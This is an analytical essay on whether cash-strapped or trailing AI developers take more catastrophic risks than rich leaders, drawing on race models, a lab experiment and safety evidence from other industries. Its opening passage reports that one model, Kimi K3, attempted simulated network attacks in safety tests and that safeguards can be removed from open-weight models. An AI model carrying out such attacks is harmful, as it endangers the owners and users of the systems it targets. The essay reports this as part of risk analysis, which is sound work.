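Weaker safeguards can partly make up for a model's lower capability, so a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from the more capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted.

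Whether a delay reduces harm depends on what other people do in the meantime. Software companies can use the leader's model to find and repair flaws before a laggard's model can exploit them. A delay of a few months would help much less against a new disease if vaccines and protective equipment took years to prepare.

The companies in the table are behind, but they could all afford to train new models. A developer that can't will fall another month behind each month. If it was three months behind when its money ran short and it survived for another year, its model would be 15 months behind the frontier. A slow decline therefore makes a last gamble less dangerous. But a sudden crisis, such as a large payment that the company can't refinance, could leave it with a model close to the frontier and only weeks to use it.

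### Laggards with rich owners

Most of these constraints are much weaker for a laggard with a rich owner. SpaceX could borrow when, according to Musk, companies dependent on AI could not. Axios describes both SpaceX and Meta as spending billions on talent, infrastructure and acquisitions to catch up. But their money is limited too. Osmonbekov reported that Meta's spending on chips and data centers had pushed its free cash flow to minus $2.1 billion by October.

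High pay helps such a company keep its researchers but doesn't guarantee that they'll stay. Google lost several of its top AI people in 2026, including its chief scientist. Two months after Axios reported those departures, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which brought it closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Much of the work on that model may have come before they left, so their absence could affect later models.

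The model's weakness offers little protection here either, because Grok 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon came close to the leaders. Customers and managers' personal stakes are still restraints, and may be stronger ones than at a small company. A disaster could drive customers away from the owner's other businesses, and the owner's executives have a thriving company to lose. The hope of being bought no longer restrains the laggard, because it already has a rich owner.

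## The case that solvent leaders are the greater danger

A financially healthy developer can also accept a dangerous bet. In the earlier example, the shareholders of a company worth $80 billion refused the hasty release because it had only a 10% chance of success. A leader would probably have better odds, since it has more engineers, chips and customers. Suppose the release has a 20% chance of success, a 75% chance of a flop and the same 5% chance of disaster. With the same payoffs, the shares would be worth 63.65 on average if the company releases and 60 if it continues safely, so the shareholders now want the release. Outsiders still face expected harm of 25.

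Nobody with money in this company has much reason to stop it. Its lenders lose only 1 on average, compared with 11.75 at the failing company, and this company's total value rises from 80 to 82.65.

The solvent company's shareholders have some reason to support safeguards. The month of testing that turns every disaster into a flop would gain them 2.35 on average, while it gained the failing company's shareholders nothing. But they would refuse the testing if the delay cut the chance of success by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

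On this view, failure adds little to the danger, because no developer could pay for a catastrophe and all of them gain from speed. The leaders also have the most capable models, so their mistakes could do the most harm.

### Whether the leaders could pay

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups probably could not. Trout put Anthropic in this group, though he thought it was the most likely of them to raise more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors had valued at $300 billion but which had lost about $5 billion in 2024. Its investors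 might respond to a large damages claim by putting in more money or by trying to get out. He thought xAI was financially safer because Elon Musk's wealth backed it.

These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and some are badly out of date. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic. In September 2026 the company had $146.6 billion of liquidity, more than seven times the amount in his test, and it has since raised more by going public. xAI now has SpaceX's financial backing. At least two of the companies Trout examined are therefore much better able to pay than they were.

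But a catastrophe can cost far more than $20 billion. Damages on the scale of Hurricane Katrina would use up most of Anthropic's September liquidity, and a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic would bankrupt any company. So the claim that every developer is judgment-proof holds only for the largest disasters. A rich leader would have to pay for $50 billion of harm that a failing developer could ignore.

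Trout concluded that the race for market share probably distorts developers' decisions more than their inability to pay does. He wrote that this surprised him because he had earlier argued the opposite. He argued partly from intuition, doubting that Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents.

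His argument about customers is more persuasive. Competition rewards a developer for fixing frequent errors, such as a chatbot's invented facts, because customers notice them. Preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, so a developer in a close race, whether rich or poor, has little commercial reason to spend money on it.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

A rich company has a lot to lose in a catastrophe, which ought to make it cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that this restraint disappears when the catastrophe would hit every competitor equally. Tan modeled two states, but the reasoning could apply to companies.

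Each player decides whether to deploy a powerful AI system first or let its rival do so. The system is safe with probability q. If it is safe, the first player to deploy wins a prize A, and the other gets nothing. Deployment costs K, and a catastrophe costs each player H, whoever caused it. Deploying first is therefore worth

qA − (1 − q)H − K,

and letting the rival deploy is worth

−(1 − q)H.

The difference is qA − K. H has dropped out, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice.

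Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 2,000. A player that deploys first expects to lose 120, while one that waits and lets the other deploy expects to lose 200. Each would therefore rather deploy first, although neither would deploy if it were alone. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected losses would be 320 and 400, so deploying first would still be better by 80.

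Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. With these numbers, it covers every prize between about 11 and 233. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it raises the prize needed for deployment to be worthwhile in expectation, but not the prize needed to start a race.

This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival were only 50% likely to deploy after the first player held back, and nothing happened otherwise, the average loss from waiting would be 100, and waiting would be the better choice. The player should wait whenever it thinks the rival is less than 60% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, that threshold would rise to 80%, so the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan's result therefore describes the last stage of a race better than its early years, when one company's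 restraint might still change what others do.

Solvency matters again if part of the loss falls only on the player that deployed. For example, a court would collect damages from the company that released the system, and it could collect more from a rich company than from a poor one.

Tan also describes a motive that a company can have whatever its finances, and that may be common among leaders. A player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the player in the example thought its rival's system was only 80% likely to be safe, its expected loss from waiting would be 400 rather than 200.

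### How many companies, and how rich

The number of competitors may matter more than the finances of any one of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety spending lowers the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

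In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm no longer expects to benefit from achieving AGI and races even though it expects to lose by achieving it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely, plausibly because a firm in a crowded race has no good future to protect, so it spends the extra money trying to win.

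Money therefore makes developers safer only in a race with few competitors. In a crowded race, the danger comes from well-funded companies, and a shortage of money would reduce it. It is hard to know whether the AI industry counts as crowded, because the number of competitors at which the effect reverses depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The result also concerns the resources of all the firms together, so it doesn't show what happens when one runs short while its rivals stay rich.

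*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, two competitors are the worst case and additional ones reduce recklessness. With more competitors, a small step toward recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but it adds just as much risk. Restraint in the model only lowers a firm's chance of winning, so firms don't have to divide a budget between safety and speed. The claim that more companies make the race more dangerous therefore depends on how much safety and speed compete for the same resources, and in AI development they compete for both chips and researchers.

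Polborn also found that all the competitors end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on whichever competitor most values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe. That could easily be a failing developer. Its healthy rivals would then relax their own safeguards to keep up, so its distress could make the whole industry more dangerous even if it never released anything harmful itself.

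### How much of the danger comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race. It models three equally equipped developers from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster brings profits sooner and improves the odds of winning the race prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any one developer wipes out all three.

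If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a single rule gave all three the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6%.

Racing developers go faster for two reasons. Each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two, and each wants to take the prize from them. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole period, by at least

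Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's numbers, Nr is 0.0075 and the contest adds 0.075, so a developer demands a reduction of about 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule.

The share of the extra risk that the contest explains depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. If each developer first counted all the danger it creates, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest next would account for only 39% of the total reduction. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed.

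| Probability of catastrophe when all race | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These shares are illustrations, not estimates for the real industry. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that split. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability at full speed were below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make the developers race at the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10%, though the surveys don't assume a full-speed race.

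None of these developers is short of money, so the model shows that a dangerous race doesn't require a failing company. It also suggests that one company's failure could make the others safer, since the probability of catastrophe falls to 53% with two developers instead of three. A company that closed would therefore reduce the danger, though perhaps not if it took a last gamble first. If one of the three instead slowed to the common rule's pace while the others kept racing, the probability would fall only to 57%.

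### Future profits as a restraint

A healthy company has future profits to protect, unlike a failing one. Shavell's model of judgment-proof injurers includes only the assets they own today. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, economists whose work Trout summarizes, added the profits a company would earn by surviving. In their model, a company can fail because of an accident or because it runs out of money. A company that mainly fears an accident may take even more care than one that could pay for all the harm. A company that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending on safeguards makes running out more likely.

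Gan's results also support this reply, because companies with less to fall back on put more of their computing power into capability research. Each of the three developers keeps some value no matter who wins the prize. If that value were three times as large and the prize stayed the same, they would cut capability research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it were a third as large, they would put 95% into capability research, and the probability would rise to 81%.

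However, future profits don't always prevent a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may race even though a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

Whether a more valuable company is less willing to gamble depends largely on whether the gain from success grows with the company. In the worked example with a 20% chance of success, shareholders accept the release until their shares are worth about 133, above which they have too much to lose. But a company with more customers may gain more from a better model. If the gain from success and the loss from a flop both grew in proportion to the company, and a disaster still destroyed it, its shareholders would accept the release at any size.

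The following figures are the average gain to shareholders from the release, in billions of dollars.

| | 10% chance of success | 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Failing company, worth 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Healthy company, worth 80 | −5.85 | 3.65 |

If the chance is 10%, only the failing company releases the system, so its failure creates the danger. If the chance is 20%, both companies release it, and each exposes outsiders to the same expected harm of 25.

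The two views therefore disagree about whether developers take more risks as their finances weaken, even if the prize, the rivals and the odds of winning stay the same. The best evidence would come from companies that lost their funding for reasons unrelated to the race, such as the collapse of a lender. If they cut safeguards more than equally placed rivals did, failure is a danger in itself. If they behaved like those rivals, and rich and poor companies alike took more risks when a competitor drew close, the leaders deserve more of the worry. Such cases are hard to find in AI because, as Trout points out, a startup that falls behind can lose its investors, so financial trouble and pressure from the race often come together.

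## Whether being behind makes a developer take more risk

Falling behind may change how careful a developer is, even while its investors are still generous. This is the first point on which the views disagree. If the case for a last gamble is right, a laggard becomes less careful as its chances of winning shrink. If laggards are mostly too weak to matter, a wide gap makes the race less intense because the company behind eventually gives up. If solvent leaders are the main danger, a laggard matters mostly because of the pressure it puts on them.

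### Giving up or trying a long shot

Economists first studied this problem in patent races, where several companies pay for research but only the first to finish gets the patent. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a company with a tiny head start can keep its rivals out, because a rival that expects to finish second has no reason to pay for the research. That changes if the rival can leapfrog, meaning that a lucky result could put it closer to the discovery than the leader.

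Laggards in real races don't always give way to the leader. Doraszelski (2003) gave the example of Celera Genomics, which in 1998 challenged the Human Genome Project to be first to sequence the human genome. The project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but Celera completed a draft in 2000 and, in Doraszelski's telling, won as the underdog. Earlier models could not explain this, because in some the laggard gives way to the leader, and in others a company's accumulated knowledge doesn't affect how anyone competes.

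In other economic models, the laggard chooses how to compete as well as how hard. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, players can't improve their average progress, but they can make it more variable. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a laggard may even choose a less promising research path because the leader is on a different one. If both followed the same path, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard would stay behind.

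The size of the gap can also determine which technology a company pursues. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models companies that can each use a standard technology or a "crazy" one. The standard technology usually works, but it costs a follower more the further behind it is. The crazy one seldom works but costs the same regardless of the gap, so a follower switches to it once the gap is large enough.

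Players in Cabral and Anderson's model can't leave the contest, but those in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) can drop out at any time, and a follower stays to try its risky move only if it is not too far behind. Whether a competitor that is far behind gambles or quits therefore depends on what it costs to stay. A frontier developer has to keep paying for computing power and researchers, which makes quitting more attractive than it would be for a competitor that could try a long shot cheaply.

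In all these models, "risk" means uncertainty about whether the research will work. A developer that spends its last money on an unproven training method is taking a risk in this sense, even if its products stay as safe as before. The patent-race models partly support the idea that laggards gamble on research, but they don't show whether those developers also cut safeguards.

### When a laggard cuts corners

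Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) added the possibility of disaster in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper about states competing for military technology. They labeled the paper preliminary, and economists were still citing that version in September 2026.

In the model, two players each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, both choose whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology up to their own level. More capable versions are more likely to win the race. But below level 3, a player poorly understands the best version it can build, so deploying that version is more likely to cause a disaster than deploying a less capable one. A player that waits may learn more before the next period. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

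The winner's payoff is 0, and each player loses 1 if there is a disaster. A player whose rival wins loses e, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. They assume e is less than 1, so both players would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

A simplified version shows what the laggard weighs. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise its rival wins. Deploying is then the better choice when

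e(w + d) > d.

The left side is the harm the laggard avoids by preventing its rival's victory, and the right side is the expected harm from a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a laggard that considers losing half as bad as a disaster needs more than a 5% chance of winning. If it considers losing only a fifth as bad, it needs more than 20%.

The full model gives a similar result. The laggard cuts corners only if it strongly dislikes losing and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning. Otherwise it waits, and deploys only if it catches up.

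A close race can be safer than an unequal one. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a laggard's best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance, because it would understand the technology better. But when the laggard doesn't much mind losing or has almost no chance of winning, it does nothing while it is behind, and the danger rises if it draws level.

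Safety research can also encourage a laggard to deploy. In another example, e is 0.3 and the laggard's attempt has a 50% chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster. Under the simplified rule, the laggard deploys if the chance of disaster is below 15%. In the full model, where the laggard might also catch up and the leader might cause a disaster, the threshold is about 17%. A safety improvement that lowered the chance of disaster from just above that threshold to just below it would make a disaster more likely overall, because the laggard would deploy instead of waiting.

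### What a company loses when a rival wins

For a company, e compares two losses, both measured from the value of winning. One is what its shareholders lose if a rival wins, and the other is what they lose in a disaster:

e = (value if it wins − value if a rival wins) / (value if it wins − value after a disaster).

The table applies the simplified rule to three laggards, assuming a 5% chance of disaster. It shows values to shareholders in billions of dollars. The first two resemble the indebted company and the debt-free laggard in the earlier examples. The third belongs to a rich company with other businesses.

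| Laggard | If it wins | If a rival wins | After a disaster | e | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indebted | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | any |
| No debts, no other business | 80 | 2 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.13% |
| Part of a rich company | 1,000 | 922 | 0 | 0.078 | 59% |

The rich company is cautious because it would lose everything in a disaster. If it would lose only 100, e would rise to 0.78 and a 1.4% chance of winning would be enough. So a rich owner makes a laggard careful only to the extent that the owner expects to pay for the harm.

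Stafford and colleagues encourage this kind of translation. They say enmity can equally be read as how desperate a player is to win, and suggest that technology companies face similar pressures. They cite Facebook, where managers tolerated harmful content for the sake of the business, according to a whistleblower's allegations in the press. They also found that their main results hold when a disaster mostly hurts the player that caused it.

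The translation fails for the indebted company, the most important case here. Its shareholders get nothing whether a rival wins or a disaster happens, so e equals 1. The simplified rule still favors deploying, but Stafford and colleagues proved their results only for e below 1. Their model also gives both players the same e, whereas a desperate startup may be racing a rich company with much more to lose. And a state that causes a disaster loses its own citizens, while limited liability lets shareholders ignore most of the harm to other people.

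### What a laggard knows about the gap

A developer can see its competitors' products but not everything in their laboratories. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how knowledge of competitors' work changes the danger. The published paper is about states, but in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the players could also be companies.

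Each player in the model starts with a certain capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster is more likely if the winner gave up less performance for safety. When players know only their own capability, the weaker ones give up less for safety. When they also know each other's, they cut safety sharply if their capabilities are close and compete less if the gap is large.

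Suppose that the slightest advantage decides the race, that enmity is 0.9, and that giving up all safety is worth one unit of capability. If the leader is 0.45 units ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The laggard chooses only 0.05, but the leader gives up just enough safety to stay in front. The laggard therefore never deploys, so all the danger comes from the leader's response to it. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

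Openness about capabilities usually makes this race safer, except when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. In one example, openness stops making the race safer once a performance advantage of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can do harm. The more the loser contributes to the danger, the less both players spend on safety.

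Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with historical races. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil knew how far they were behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers picked one for each combination of gap and secrecy.

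AI developers are only partly open about their progress. Public benchmarks show roughly how far apart the released models are, but a developer that is behind has to guess what the leaders have not released. If it overestimates the gap, it might cut safeguards that it could have kept while still competing, or give up too early.

### A follower that races without adding danger

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 patent-race paper, returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in September 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than AI advances at full speed. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm's technology is above the threshold, and it becomes more likely the further above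 the threshold that technology is.

The follower adds no danger while it is behind, however fast it moves, because the risk depends only on the more capable of the two firms. It starts to add danger once it has overtaken the leader and is above the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh describe a pattern they call pacing, in which the follower races until it catches up. The leader's best response may be to pause, or slow to the speed of safety progress, until the follower draws level, after which both firms keep to the threshold. The leader may also do best by racing on for a while, or forever if safety is too far behind.

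The leader's behavior now depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the threshold with a small lead. If it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it holds back, and both firms stay safe permanently. If it expects the follower never to slow down, it earns about 1.5% more by racing immediately than by letting the follower catch up first. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its plan alone. Permanent pacing stops being an equilibrium if the danger is low enough, and racing stops being one if the danger is high enough. Pacing can also become harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

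This follower is much less dangerous than Stafford and colleagues' laggard, mainly because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from the most capable technology in the world. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it comes from each player's poor understanding of what it deploys, so a weak player can cause a disaster too. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 partly support both assumptions, since it was much weaker than the leaders' AI models but could still complete a simulated network attack.

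Using a single safety threshold also means assuming that both firms benefit equally from safety research. The trailing firm can read the leader's published work, but it needs people and computing power to apply it. If it has dismissed its testers, a model that the leader could run safely may be dangerous when the trailing firm runs it.

Neither model includes bankruptcy. Stafford and colleagues' laggard can wait indefinitely without paying anything, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms develop for free and always earn some profit. A real laggard with a large bill due can't afford to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's results on patience hint at how that might change its behavior. Firms that care less about later profits have less reason to pace, and a developer that expects to close next year has little reason to care about them. But their model assumes both firms are equally patient, so it can't show how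 a healthy leader would respond to a desperate follower.

### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in a simple version of the race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

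In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points that round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The player with the most steps at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

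Unsafe choices also put a player who won or tied at risk of a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost faced no such risk.

Under these rules, choosing Unsafe even once could greatly raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright but face a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected score of about 99 points.

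Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rate was 56% in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, played Unsafe more often, at 64%.

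The result in the title came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after seeing that the predictions had failed. They estimated how a player's lead affected the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient on being a step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048) after accounting for the player's first move, so each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. Without that adjustment, the coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

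The effect also depends on the players' last moves. Adding the published coefficients gives the estimated effect of a one-step lead after each pair of moves. A negative number means that being ahead is associated with less Unsafe play.

| Last round | With first move included | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
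| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead is instead associated with more Unsafe play. This situation was common, since more than half of all moves were Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran simpler analyses that ignored these combinations. The coefficients on being ahead were slightly positive (0.106 and 0.065), but neither was significant at the 5% level.

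In this game, a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the other player. Race winners played Unsafe more often on average than losers, but the rules guaranteed this within each pair, so it doesn't show that winning made anyone reckless. A player who is behind has usually been the more cautious of the two and may keep choosing Safe out of habit, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random could separate the effect of being behind from the effect of habit.

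The title's claim has very little support. It rests on one borderline result among many, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their associations don't establish cause and effect. They have better evidence that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). This finding was exploratory too, but it appeared in every version of their main analysis. Their theoretical model reproduces the broad differences between the groups with players who either never change or copy the rival's last move, regardless of who is ahead.

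The experiment is also a poor guide to safety decisions because the setback fell only on the player who took the risk, so it can't show whether people who are behind become more willing to endanger others. It does partly resemble limited liability, because players who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points without fearing a setback, just as shareholders with worthless shares have nothing left to lose. But that motive would come from the payment rule rather than from being behind, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

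Professional tournaments offer somewhat better evidence on how position affects risk-taking. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero used data on both what competitors attempted and how well they did, so they could separate risk-taking from results. Competitors just behind the leaders took greater risks, while those at the top or far down the ranking took less. Stafford and colleagues expect much the same of a laggard that badly wants to win. If AI companies behave like this, a developer a few months behind the frontier is more likely to cut corners than one years behind, and its models are also more capable of doing harm.

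## Whether companies short of money cut safety in other industries

The views also differ on whether losing money in itself makes a company less safe. This is easier to study in airlines, factories and oil companies than in AI, where financial trouble is hard to separate from pressure from the race. Some of those companies lost money because a commodity price fell or credit became scarce, which had little to do with how well they were run.

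### Unprofitable airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. She used the previous year's margin because an accident costs money and could cause a bad year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

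Bad management might cause both losses and crashes, so Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones. The link between losses and crashes became stronger.

The link between profit margins and accidents was also stronger at small airlines. In the statistically clear estimates, the same rise in margin went with about 14 to 19% fewer accidents at small airlines, while the six largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely. She couldn't rule out from her data that the true effect was the same at airlines of every size.

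The main weakness is that accidents are rare. Even with nearly 1,000 of them, Rose's basic estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. She also looked at reported incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident, which are far more common. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines, but large airlines reported more incidents after profitable years. Airlines report many of these events themselves, so the figures partly reflect how candid they are. Rose also could not tell whether unprofitable airlines lacked the cash for safety or had owners with less to lose.

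A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Rose measured how profitable an airline was and Madsen measured how far it was from its goal, so they could both be right. If Madsen is right, the most dangerous company may be one that could still reach its target by cutting costs a little more, rather than one with no hope of reaching it.

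### Factories with less cash

Workplace injuries are common enough to allow more precise tests. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so the result isn't simply due to dangerous industries borrowing more. The effect is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries.

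A company that borrows heavily may also be changing in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table gives their estimate of how injuries would respond to a one-standard-deviation change in a company's cash flow.

| Event | Companies affected | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less clear when they matched workplaces within an industry |
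| Credit freeze of 2007–2008 | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed beforehand |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 affected companies |

These figures are extrapolations, because the tax break and the credit freeze were each worth only about 30% of a standard deviation of cash flow. The injury rate actually changed by 2% to 3%. Still, the events affected different companies, and all three results are in the same direction.

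The neglect seems to have hurt shareholders too. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each extra injury lowered a company's value by about $99,000. This suggests that many of these companies lacked the cash for safety spending that would have paid off later, rather than gaining by passing costs to their workers. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw said that a company with cash flow problems often services its debt "at the expense of softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes years to appear.

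An earlier study, published by Filer and Golbe in 2003, found instead that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each workplace with itself at different times. The study also counted violations rather than injuries, and a company can let its workplaces become more dangerous without breaking a rule that inspectors check.

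A company's financial trouble may also harm its customers. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether financial trouble caused the recalls, they used two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, since they cover only defects that someone found and acted on. A company short of cash might put off an expensive recall, in which case the link between financial trouble and dangerous products would be stronger than the one measured.

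More money can make a workplace safer or more dangerous, depending on where it comes from. Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied US metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022). Shocks that only gave a mine more cash lowered its injury rate. But when the price of its metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules went up substantially, even though the mine was richer. Time spent on safety takes time away from digging, which loses the mine more money when the metal is valuable.

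The mines provide the best evidence from another industry for the view that solvent leaders are the greater danger. An AI boom gives developers more cash, but it also makes each week of delay more expensive, and in the mines the higher cost of delay had the larger effect on safety.

### Companies that can leave the bill behind

Evidence about cash doesn't show how much limited liability matters. A windfall lets a company pay for safety, but it also gives shareholders more to lose, so even the three events in the table can't fully separate the effect of having cash from the effect of limited liability. The 1998 US Supreme Court ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* comes closer, because it changed who would pay for certain harms without giving any company more cash.

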